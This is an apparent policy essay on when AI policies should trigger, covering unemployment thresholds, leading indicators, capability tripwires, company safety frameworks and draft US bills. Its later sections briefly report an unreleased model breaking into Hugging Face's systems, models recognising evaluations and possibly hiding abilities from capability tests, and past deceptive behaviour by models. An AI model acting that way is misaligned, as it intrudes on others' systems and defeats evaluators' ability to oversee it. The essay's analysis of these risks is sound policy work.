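The Great Recession gives some idea of how late these rules might trigger. It began when economic activity peaked in December 2007 and ended in June 2009. The table shows the first month whose national unemployment data would have met each rule. BLS published each figure early in the following month.

| Rule | Action | First month met |
|---|---|---|
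| U-4 above 5 percent (Casar) | Higher tax on AI companies | By January 2008 |
| Three-month average up 0.5 points (2025 bill) | 13 more weeks of benefits | April 2008 |
| Three-month average of 5.5 percent (2025 bill) | 13 more weeks of benefits | July 2008 |
| Above 5.5 percent for two quarters (Schatz) | Government-wide focus on jobs | December 2008 |
| 8.5 percent (Wyden) | Up to 52 weeks of benefits | March 2009 |
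| 10 percent (Anthropic, Tier 2) | Longer benefits, limits on the pace of displacement | October 2009 |

A strict 10 percent rule would have taken effect in October 2009, four months after the recession ended. Anthropic says "about" 10 percent, so a government might have acted that May, when unemployment was 9.4 percent, or it might have spent months arguing over whether that was close enough. Anthropic calls Tier 2 "recession-level disruption", but most US recessions since 1948 did not push unemployment to 10 percent. It peaked at 9.0 percent after the mid-1970s recession, 7.8 percent after the 1990–91 recession and 6.3 percent after the 2001 recession.

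A slow rise would take much longer to reach these levels. If AI added 0.05 percentage points a month to October 2026's rate of 4.1 percent, unemployment would pass 5.5 percent after more than two years, 8.5 percent after about seven and 10 percent after nearly ten.

Measurement causes very little of this delay. The CPS can reliably detect a national change of about 0.46 percentage points between two months, and a rise from 5 to 10 percent is about eleven times as large. Sampling error is therefore very unlikely to trigger Tier 2 by mistake, but by the time the trigger is met, the government would have known for a long time that unemployment was rising.

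### How much sooner an exposure comparison could react

A rise in the unemployment rate from 5 to 10 percent means about 5 percent of the labour force, or 8.5 million people, have lost a job and not found another. The number who lost a job at some point would be larger, because many would have found another or stopped looking.

Massenkoff and McCrory's comparison of exposed and unexposed workers can detect a rise of about 1 point in the unemployment rate of the exposed quarter of the workforce. That rise adds 0.25 points to national unemployment, one twentieth of the difference between Tiers 1 and 2. If the rise is gradual and the government wants 80 percent power, the exposed group's rate might have to rise by 2.8 points, which adds 0.7 points nationally, about a seventh of the difference between the tiers.

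If AI added 0.05 percentage points a month to the national unemployment rate, and all of the added unemployment were among exposed workers, the unemployment rate for those workers would rise by 0.2 points a month. Their rate would rise by 2.8 points in 14 months, while the national rate would take more than eight years to go from 5 to 10 percent.

Anthropic's economists designed the exposure comparison for effects too ambiguous to see in headline figures. The company's policy framework still uses the headline unemployment rate, with good reason, because anyone can look it up and see whether it has crossed a threshold. The exposure comparison depends on which tasks count as exposed, how researchers divide the groups and how they adjust for other differences. Voters who had to accept a new tax or limits on AI because of that comparison might reasonably distrust it.

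The definition of unemployment has changed little since BLS redesigned the survey in 1994, whereas exposure scores need updating whenever AI improves. Massenkoff and McCrory's scores also depend on Claude usage data, so Anthropic would supply part of the evidence for restrictions on its own customers.

The unemployment rate also counts people regardless of their occupation or why they lost their job, including any whom AI displaced from occupations with low exposure scores. A government could use the comparison to trigger an official review and the unemployment rate to trigger benefits. This would fit Anthropic's framework, which proposes a small government unit to track AI's effects and flag early signals.

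### Where the unemployment rate misleads

The unemployment rate falls when unemployed people stop looking for work. With 7 million people unemployed in a labour force of 170.7 million, the rate is 4.1 percent. If a million of them stopped looking, it would fall to 3.5 percent even though nobody had found a job. U-4, which also counts discouraged workers, would stay about the same if all of that million counted as discouraged, but it would still leave out graduates who returned to university instead of looking for work.

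The unemployment rate also doesn't show whether AI or a recession caused job losses. Monthly US unemployment has reached 10 percent three times since 1948, in 1982–83, 2009 and 2020, and AI caused none of these episodes. Anthropic says that governments should respond to the severity of "AI-driven" disruption, so it presumably would not want pace rules to apply in such cases. But it does not say how to determine whether AI caused a rise in unemployment.

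Output normally falls in a recession, whereas Anthropic's worst case combines very high unemployment with record output. A law could therefore restrict AI only when both occur. This would prevent many false alarms, but not those caused by slow recoveries. In 2011, US output was above its pre-recession peak while unemployment was still about 9 percent, which would have triggered such a rule at Wyden's threshold of 8.5 percent.

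The right policy for a given unemployment rate can also depend on how long the problem will last. *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) distinguishes a short-lived rise in unemployment, when support should insure incomes and help people move to new work, from a lasting shortage of jobs, when the usual worry that benefits discourage work matters less. Anthropic makes a similar distinction and warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting one, because they tie people's income more closely to employment. It would phase out some Tier 1 and Tier 2 measures as Tier 3 approached. A government cannot tell from a 10 percent unemployment rate, at least at first, whether the shock is temporary or lasting.

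### From a trigger to a payment

A trigger saves time only if Congress has already passed the law behind it. Even then, it may not act faster than Congress in a sudden crisis. On 26 March 2020, the government reported that new unemployment claims had exceeded 3 million in a week. The president signed a large relief law the next day. The first monthly unemployment rate above 10 percent came out six weeks later, on 8 May, and none of the rules in the table above would have fired before then. Congress was also fairly quick in 2008, when it created emergency benefits by the end of June, nine months before unemployment reached 8.5 percent.

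Congress has been less reliable at continuing aid. The 2020 law added $600 a week to benefits but set a fixed end date, so the supplement stopped at the end of July, when unemployment was 10.2 percent. In 2010, Congress let the emergency programme lapse for about seven weeks in June and July, with unemployment above 9 percent. A rule based on the unemployment rate could have prevented both gaps. It might also start aid sooner if AI raised unemployment gradually, because there might never be a week alarming enough to make Congress act.

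States then have to pay the benefits. Anthropic notes that many still run unemployment insurance on old computer systems, which could not handle the number of claims in the pandemic. States took months to introduce emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. If a rate takes three weeks to publish, a state needs two months to reprogram its system and applicants wait another three weeks, payments would start about three and a half months after the threshold was crossed. If unemployment rose as fast as it did in 2008–09, from 5 to 10 percent in 18 months, the rate would rise by another point before payments began, adding about 1.7 million unemployed people.

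Anthropic's proposed payments to people who never qualified for benefits would probably take longer to deliver than an extension of unemployment insurance. States already have records on people drawing unemployment insurance, but they would have to collect applications from new graduates and check that they had been looking for work. Even among unemployed people who may be eligible for unemployment insurance, almost 75 percent had not applied, according to a 2022 BLS finding cited by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth.

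A policy with a high threshold may also start too late for the first people who lose their jobs. Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop at 12. If unemployment again took 18 months to rise from 5 to 10 percent, someone laid off at the start who could not find work would run out of benefits a year before Tier 2 began in most states, and about 15 months before in Florida. Extended Benefits might fill part of the gap, but its triggers often fail. Anthropic proposes reforming them so that extensions are automatic and the same in every state.

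### Measures that must start before the harm

Anthropic ties some policies to an unemployment trigger, but it wants governments to improve their statistics and benefit systems now, since neither would be ready in time if work began at 10 percent unemployment.

Anthropic also argues that the investment accounts it proposes have to start before disruption is visible. The federal government already puts money into accounts for newborn children. Anthropic would extend these to young adults and workers in occupations exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. The accounts can currently hold only index funds. Anthropic would also allow stakes in AI companies, so that people would gain directly if those companies did well. It would let people withdraw money to retrain or move for work.

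The accounts need time to grow. At a return of 5 percent a year after inflation, a deposit of $1,000 would be worth about $1,160 after three years and $2,650 after twenty. Anthropic accepts that people who lose their jobs soon would get little from the accounts and would need income support instead. If a government opened the accounts only once unemployment reached 10 percent, they would contain little more than the original deposit when people needed them.

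## Acting on leading indicators instead of observed harm

A trigger based on unemployment or incident counts fires only after people have been hurt, and the response takes more time. If the harm is growing quickly, it may be far larger when the response takes effect. A trigger based on a leading indicator could start the response sooner, but the indicator may also rise without any harm following.

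### How much warning a policy needs

A trigger can prevent a given level of harm only if

warning time > time to detect + time to decide + time to deliver

Warning time is the time between the indicator crossing its threshold and the harm reaching the level the policy should prevent. Detection time includes delays caused by publication and by noise in the data. Delivery time includes everything from hiring staff to reprogramming computers.

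Suppose a type of fraud doubles every six months and has just reached $1 billion a month, the threshold for a response. The regulator needs 3 months to detect this, 3 to decide what to do and 12 to put the full response in place. In those 18 months the fraud doubles three times:

harm on arrival = harm at the threshold × 2^(delay / doubling time) = $1 billion × 2^(18/6) = $8 billion a month

Losses during the wait total about $61 billion, compared with about $9 billion in the whole period before the threshold was reached. To keep the fraud below $1 billion a month, the regulator would have to act when it reaches $125 million a month, which is possible only if the regulator can detect fraud on that scale.

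The same limit applies to jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory's comparison can detect a rise in unemployment of about 1 percentage point among the most exposed quarter of workers. If the rise doubled every six months and help arrived 18 months after detection at that level, it would reach 8 points by then, or about 3.4 million more people out of work. Limiting it to 4 points would require acting on a rise of half a point, which the comparison would usually fail to detect.

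In these examples, each six months of warning would halve the harm present when the policy response arrives, but warning matters less when harm grows slowly. The share of US work hours in which people use AI grew by about half in the 18 months to mid-2026. If job losses grew at that pace, an 18-month delay would make them about 1.5 times as large. Reports of data breaches in Japan grew much faster, with five times as many a day in early October 2026 as in September.

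### Indicators that might move before the harm

| Indicator | What it measures | Speed | Evidence that it predicts harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | What a model can do under test conditions | Before release, but thorough trials take months | A few suggestive cases |
| AI use at work and in firms | How many people or firms use AI, and how much | About a month for the Census Bureau's survey of firms | Little sign yet that wider use leads to national job losses |
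| Job postings | Which workers employers want to hire | Daily from job sites, about five weeks in official figures | Good for recessions, poor for AI |
| Market prices | What investors expect companies to earn | Immediate | Individual companies, with many false alarms |

To test a leading indicator properly, researchers must set its threshold in advance, then count how often harm did and did not follow. Job vacancies have come closest to passing such a test. Adding them to unemployment data let Michaillat and Saez detect past US recessions about 40 days sooner, which is useful but small compared with a response that takes 18 months.

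Job postings are a worse guide to AI's effects. In Iscenko and Curto Millet's data, postings in the most exposed occupations began to fall well before the employment gap among young workers became clear. But the decline also began before ChatGPT's release, so a trigger based on postings would have fired before ChatGPT could have affected them.

AI use is closer to the cause of harm, but it can spread without doing much harm, as it seems to have done among Danish workers. The kind of use may matter more than the amount, since job losses among young workers in ADP's payroll records are associated with the use of Claude to automate tasks. But that finding compares use and employment over roughly the same years, so it does not show that use gives early warning of job losses. To test that, researchers would have to rank occupations by AI use in one year and check which ones lost jobs over the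 next few years.

Share prices react fastest. In May 2023, shares in Chegg, which sells homework help, lost almost half their value in a day after the company said that ChatGPT was hurting its growth. In October 2025, Chegg announced that it would cut 45 percent of its staff. The share price fall gave nearly two and a half years of warning of those cuts, but such companies are easy to pick out in hindsight. Share prices also follow profits, so an insurer's shares might well rise if it replaced its clerks with AI. For the economy as a whole, the stock market has a poor record of predicting recessions. The economist Paul Samuelson pointed out in 1966 that it had predicted some that never came.

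Capability tests may have given early warning of recent harm in cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework, in an unreleased model. It had rated earlier models one level lower, at "High". Britain's rise in AI-assisted attacks began in September, and Japan's surge in breaches came in October. The attackers presumably did not use the unreleased model, but its results were a sign of how quickly AI was getting better at hacking. Even if this was a real warning, it came only a month or two ahead, and one case is not enough to tell how often such warnings are right.

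### Tripwire capabilities

Holden Karnofsky's tripwires are the best-developed attempt to choose capability thresholds. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests that developers should need strong safeguards once a model can do any of the following:

- advise a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- help a moderately funded state programme deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind
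- make professional persuasion, such as political campaigning, much more effective per dollar
- greatly strengthen the cyber operations of a moderately funded state programme
- greatly speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software vulnerabilities
- automate or greatly accelerate AI research itself

None of these concerns jobs. Karnofsky looked for capabilities that might arrive fairly soon, that could plausibly cause harm and that developers could test for. They also had to be difficult to safeguard against, because developers could simply adopt quick and cheap safeguards early. Finally, they had to pose a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, or a non-trivial chance of one costing more than $100 billion.

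The damage has to stay that large even after society reacts. Karnofsky's counterexample is fraud. If AI made fraud much easier, early cases might lead banks to improve their detection before losses grew too large. An observed-harm trigger can work if people have time to learn from the early cases. But a biological weapon might kill thousands of people the first time anyone used it, so a trigger for that risk should use leading indicators.

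A model that fails an easy test, such as a set of biology questions, is probably not dangerous yet, but passing such a test shows little. Karnofsky therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. For example, a developer might have a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to cause harm in the real world, but no harder test would be available to settle the question. Karnofsky argues that developers should therefore assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

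### What happened as models approached the thresholds

AI companies have built similar thresholds into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI promises not to deploy models that are very capable in these areas until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Under its original framework, OpenAI also could not further develop a model that was still rated Critical after safeguards, according to the Carnegie Endowment primer.

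OpenAI is now rewriting the framework because models are approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the framework dates to 2023, so it probably needed updating, but a threshold doesn't constrain a company much if the company can rewrite it just as its models reach it.

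In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew an implied commitment to pause development and deployment if a model reached a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic will keep its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, but security strong enough to stop states from stealing its models is now only an industry recommendation.

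Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker safeguards would then set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Capability thresholds therefore have a detection lag too. If a trial took nine months and a new model came out every three, the results would describe a model three generations old.

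Companies also have a reason not to find that a model has crossed a threshold, because such a finding could require expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this was one of the justifications for the change. The threshold for AI research, for example, left much room for judgement. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced that threshold with a higher one, which a model reaches when it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

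It is unclear how much protection the old commitment gave. Williams and Freund think that dropping it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. However, they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy let it weaken its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They conclude that honesty about such limits is better than a promise the company would not keep. In April, Anthropic added a statement that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders still see a broken commitment, and that some now disregard companies' safety promises entirely.

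Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, explains in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one original goal was to create "forcing functions", which would push companies to prepare safeguards because falling short would be embarrassing. This part seems to have worked. Anthropic activated stricter protections in May 2025, although it was not certain that its models needed them. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, says that companies with such policies put more people and money into security and safety than they otherwise would have. Painter is policy director at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and helped to develop the idea.

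Voluntary thresholds can apparently persuade companies to adopt safeguards they can afford. They seem much less likely to make a company stop while its competitors carry on, so a government that needs companies to stop would have to require it by law.

### When capability runs ahead of its effects

Capability can also improve greatly without a visible effect on society. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best score on its top tier rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Over roughly the same period, the employment data stayed ambiguous. A trigger set at a score of 50 percent would have fired, but policymakers could not have inferred from it whether or when anyone would lose a job.

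This partly reflects the choice of test. Proving theorems is a small part of most people's work, and companies take time to reorganise around AI even when it can do the job. A test of ordinary office tasks would probably be a better guide, but it would still measure what AI can do instead of what employers have decided to do with it.

FrontierMath's top tier also went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in 14 months. With the top score at 97.6 percent, it can now measure little further progress. Painter described the same difficulty in early 2025, when METR compared AI models with human researchers on tasks designed to take a full working day. The models already did about as well as the humans had after two hours. He expected developers to find it increasingly hard to argue that a model was safe because it failed some test. Some triggers might therefore have to depend on measures of AI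 use or on incident reports, which would bring capability policies closer to observed harm.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an evaluation. Those evaluations tested the model's behaviour rather than the limits of its capabilities, but a model that can recognise a test could in principle also hide an ability, which would stop a capability trigger from firing.

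Some people argue that AI has already passed thresholds that should have led to a pause. They propose "retroactive" if-then commitments, in which companies would act as though they had written their rules several years ago. In 2020, for example, a cautious person might have called for a pause if AI ever showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. Models have since done so. On this view, it makes no difference that people have become used to it, and it matters little if some cases are debatable, since a pause is meant for systems that look potentially dangerous.

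The best reply is that a threshold set in 2020 would have been a guess about which capabilities were dangerous. Some of those milestones may turn out to be harmless, and Karnofsky expects companies to refine their tripwires as they learn more. It is also easy, in hindsight, to pick old thresholds that AI has since passed. Still, the argument identifies a real weakness, because a company that reconsiders every threshold when it gets there will never have to stop. One remedy would be to allow changes only on fixed dates and with an outside body's approval, and to keep applying the old rule to any model already in training.

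The people who wrote these commitments disagree about what they required. In comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says that his earlier writing relied on government action and generally discussed escape clauses. A reader objected that the original wording promised to delay AI development "if needed", and that it would be odd if this had meant only if competitors also delayed.

### The dispute over acting before the evidence

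Supporters of early action argue that for the worst harms, conclusive evidence would be the catastrophe itself. Transformer makes this argument against people who called for "evidence-based" policy while opposing a California AI safety bill. Karnofsky adds that companies build more powerful systems without waiting for a full cost-benefit analysis, so they should not wait for one before committing to safeguards. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, calls the gap between AI's progress and society's ability to put safeguards in place "a critical challenge".

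The case for waiting is that acting early could do harm if the indicators turn out to be wrong, which is the other half of the International AI Safety Report's "evidence dilemma". Karnofsky accepts that delaying useful applications of AI could sacrifice large benefits, so he reserves tripwires for very large harms. Even Transformer argues that it would be premature to write particular capability thresholds into law, because too little is known about which capabilities to look for or how to test for them. It would instead require companies to set their own thresholds and keep to them. That compromise looks weaker now that Anthropic and OpenAI have revised their thresholds as their models approached them.

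The two sides often argue about how likely the harm is, but it can matter more whether a late response would still work. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a harm costing $100 billion, and a $5 billion response would prevent half of it. Acting now has an expected net benefit of

0.2 × $50 billion − $5 billion = $5 billion

Now suppose the government waits until it knows whether the harm is real, and pays for the response only if it is. If the response still prevents half of the damage, the expected benefit is

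0.2 × ($50 billion − $5 billion) = $9 billion

so waiting is better. If the late response would prevent only a fifth of the damage, the expected benefit falls to 0.2 × ($20 billion − $5 billion), or $3 billion, and acting now is better. The two options are equal when a late response prevents 30 percent.

Income support can mostly wait until harm is observed, because a late payment still helps, although some people will have lost their homes or savings in the meantime. Safeguards against biological weapons should be triggered by leading indicators, because nothing a government does after an attack can undo it. People who disagree about the probability of harm could therefore still agree on which policies should wait.

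### Preparing on a warning and acting on harm

A government can also respond in two stages, using a leading indicator to trigger the slow, cheap preparation and waiting for observed harm before taking the expensive measure.

In the fraud example, deciding and delivering took 15 of the 18 months. If the regulator received a warning at least 15 months before fraud reached $1 billion a month, it could finish both before that point. Only the three months of detection would then delay the response, and fraud would be about $1.4 billion a month when it began instead of $8 billion. If the warning came six months ahead, the regulator would finish preparing nine months after fraud reached $1 billion a month, when it would be about $2.8 billion a month.

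Splitting the response into two stages also makes false alarms cheaper. Suppose that one warning in three is right, preparation costs $50 million and the full response costs another $1 billion. If the regulator gave the full response to every warning, three warnings would cost $3.15 billion. If it prepared after each warning but gave the full response only to the one that was right, they would cost $1.15 billion.

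For job losses, a rapid rise in automated AI use could prompt states to update their benefit systems and Congress to settle the size of any payments. The payments would start when unemployment rose by half a percentage point. For cyberattacks, a High or Critical rating for a new model could prompt regulators to count breaches daily and assemble an emergency team. The team would start helping when breaches surged.

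The two indicators should not be prone to the same errors. Unemployment and vacancies gave a joint false alarm in 2024 because they were. A recession would also reduce job postings and raise unemployment, so that pair would be a poor trigger for a tax on AI. Automated AI use is less likely to rise just because the economy is weak, although companies under pressure might adopt AI to save money.

Preparation can also lapse. After a few false alarms, a government may stop updating its systems or let trained staff leave, so the law should require regular tests of whether the government can still deliver on time.

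This design does not work for harms that are catastrophic from the start, because nobody should wait for the second signal. Both stages could use capability tests instead. If a model passed the cheap tests, preparation would start, and if it also passed a harder test, called a limit eval, the expensive safeguards would take effect. That would avoid requiring those safeguards for every model that can answer biology questions, but the limit eval would have to finish before the next model arrived.

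### The SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait

The 18 months in these examples match the delay in a real proposal, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The act would create safety requirements for the most advanced models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Its three House sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released a discussion draft on 2 December 2026, Targeted News Service reported.

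Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) discuss three bills on frontier AI in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The bill they consider strongest would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. But most of these measures would not take effect for 18 months.

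If the draft became law on 1 January 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that some people expect AI to be able to train a more powerful successor on its own as early as summer 2027. If those people are right, the limits on automated research would come about a year too late. Some delay is hard to avoid, because the government would have to hire evaluators and write standards that companies could follow.

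The Commerce Secretary's power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost at once. Jacobs describes it as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". It would let the government act faster once it detects a danger, but would do little to help it detect one. If the evaluators are among the delayed measures, the Secretary would have to base any early decision mainly on the companies' own tests.

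A draft bill from Anthropic would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The threshold is specific, but if the danger has to be imminent, the government may have only days to detect it and decide whether to block the model.

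Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would deal with slow decisions differently, by requiring government approval before a company could release an advanced model. A slow decision would then hold up the developer and its customers instead of exposing the public to a possible danger. The requirement would also delay harmless models, and approval at release would come too late for a danger that arose while a company was using the model internally.

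Congress could shorten the SAFE AI Act's wait for some measures. Incident reporting and access for evaluators are relatively cheap and easy to reverse, so they could start within a few months, while the safety standards keep the longer timetable. The law could also specify a warning, such as a Critical rating from any developer, that would bring the remaining measures into force early.
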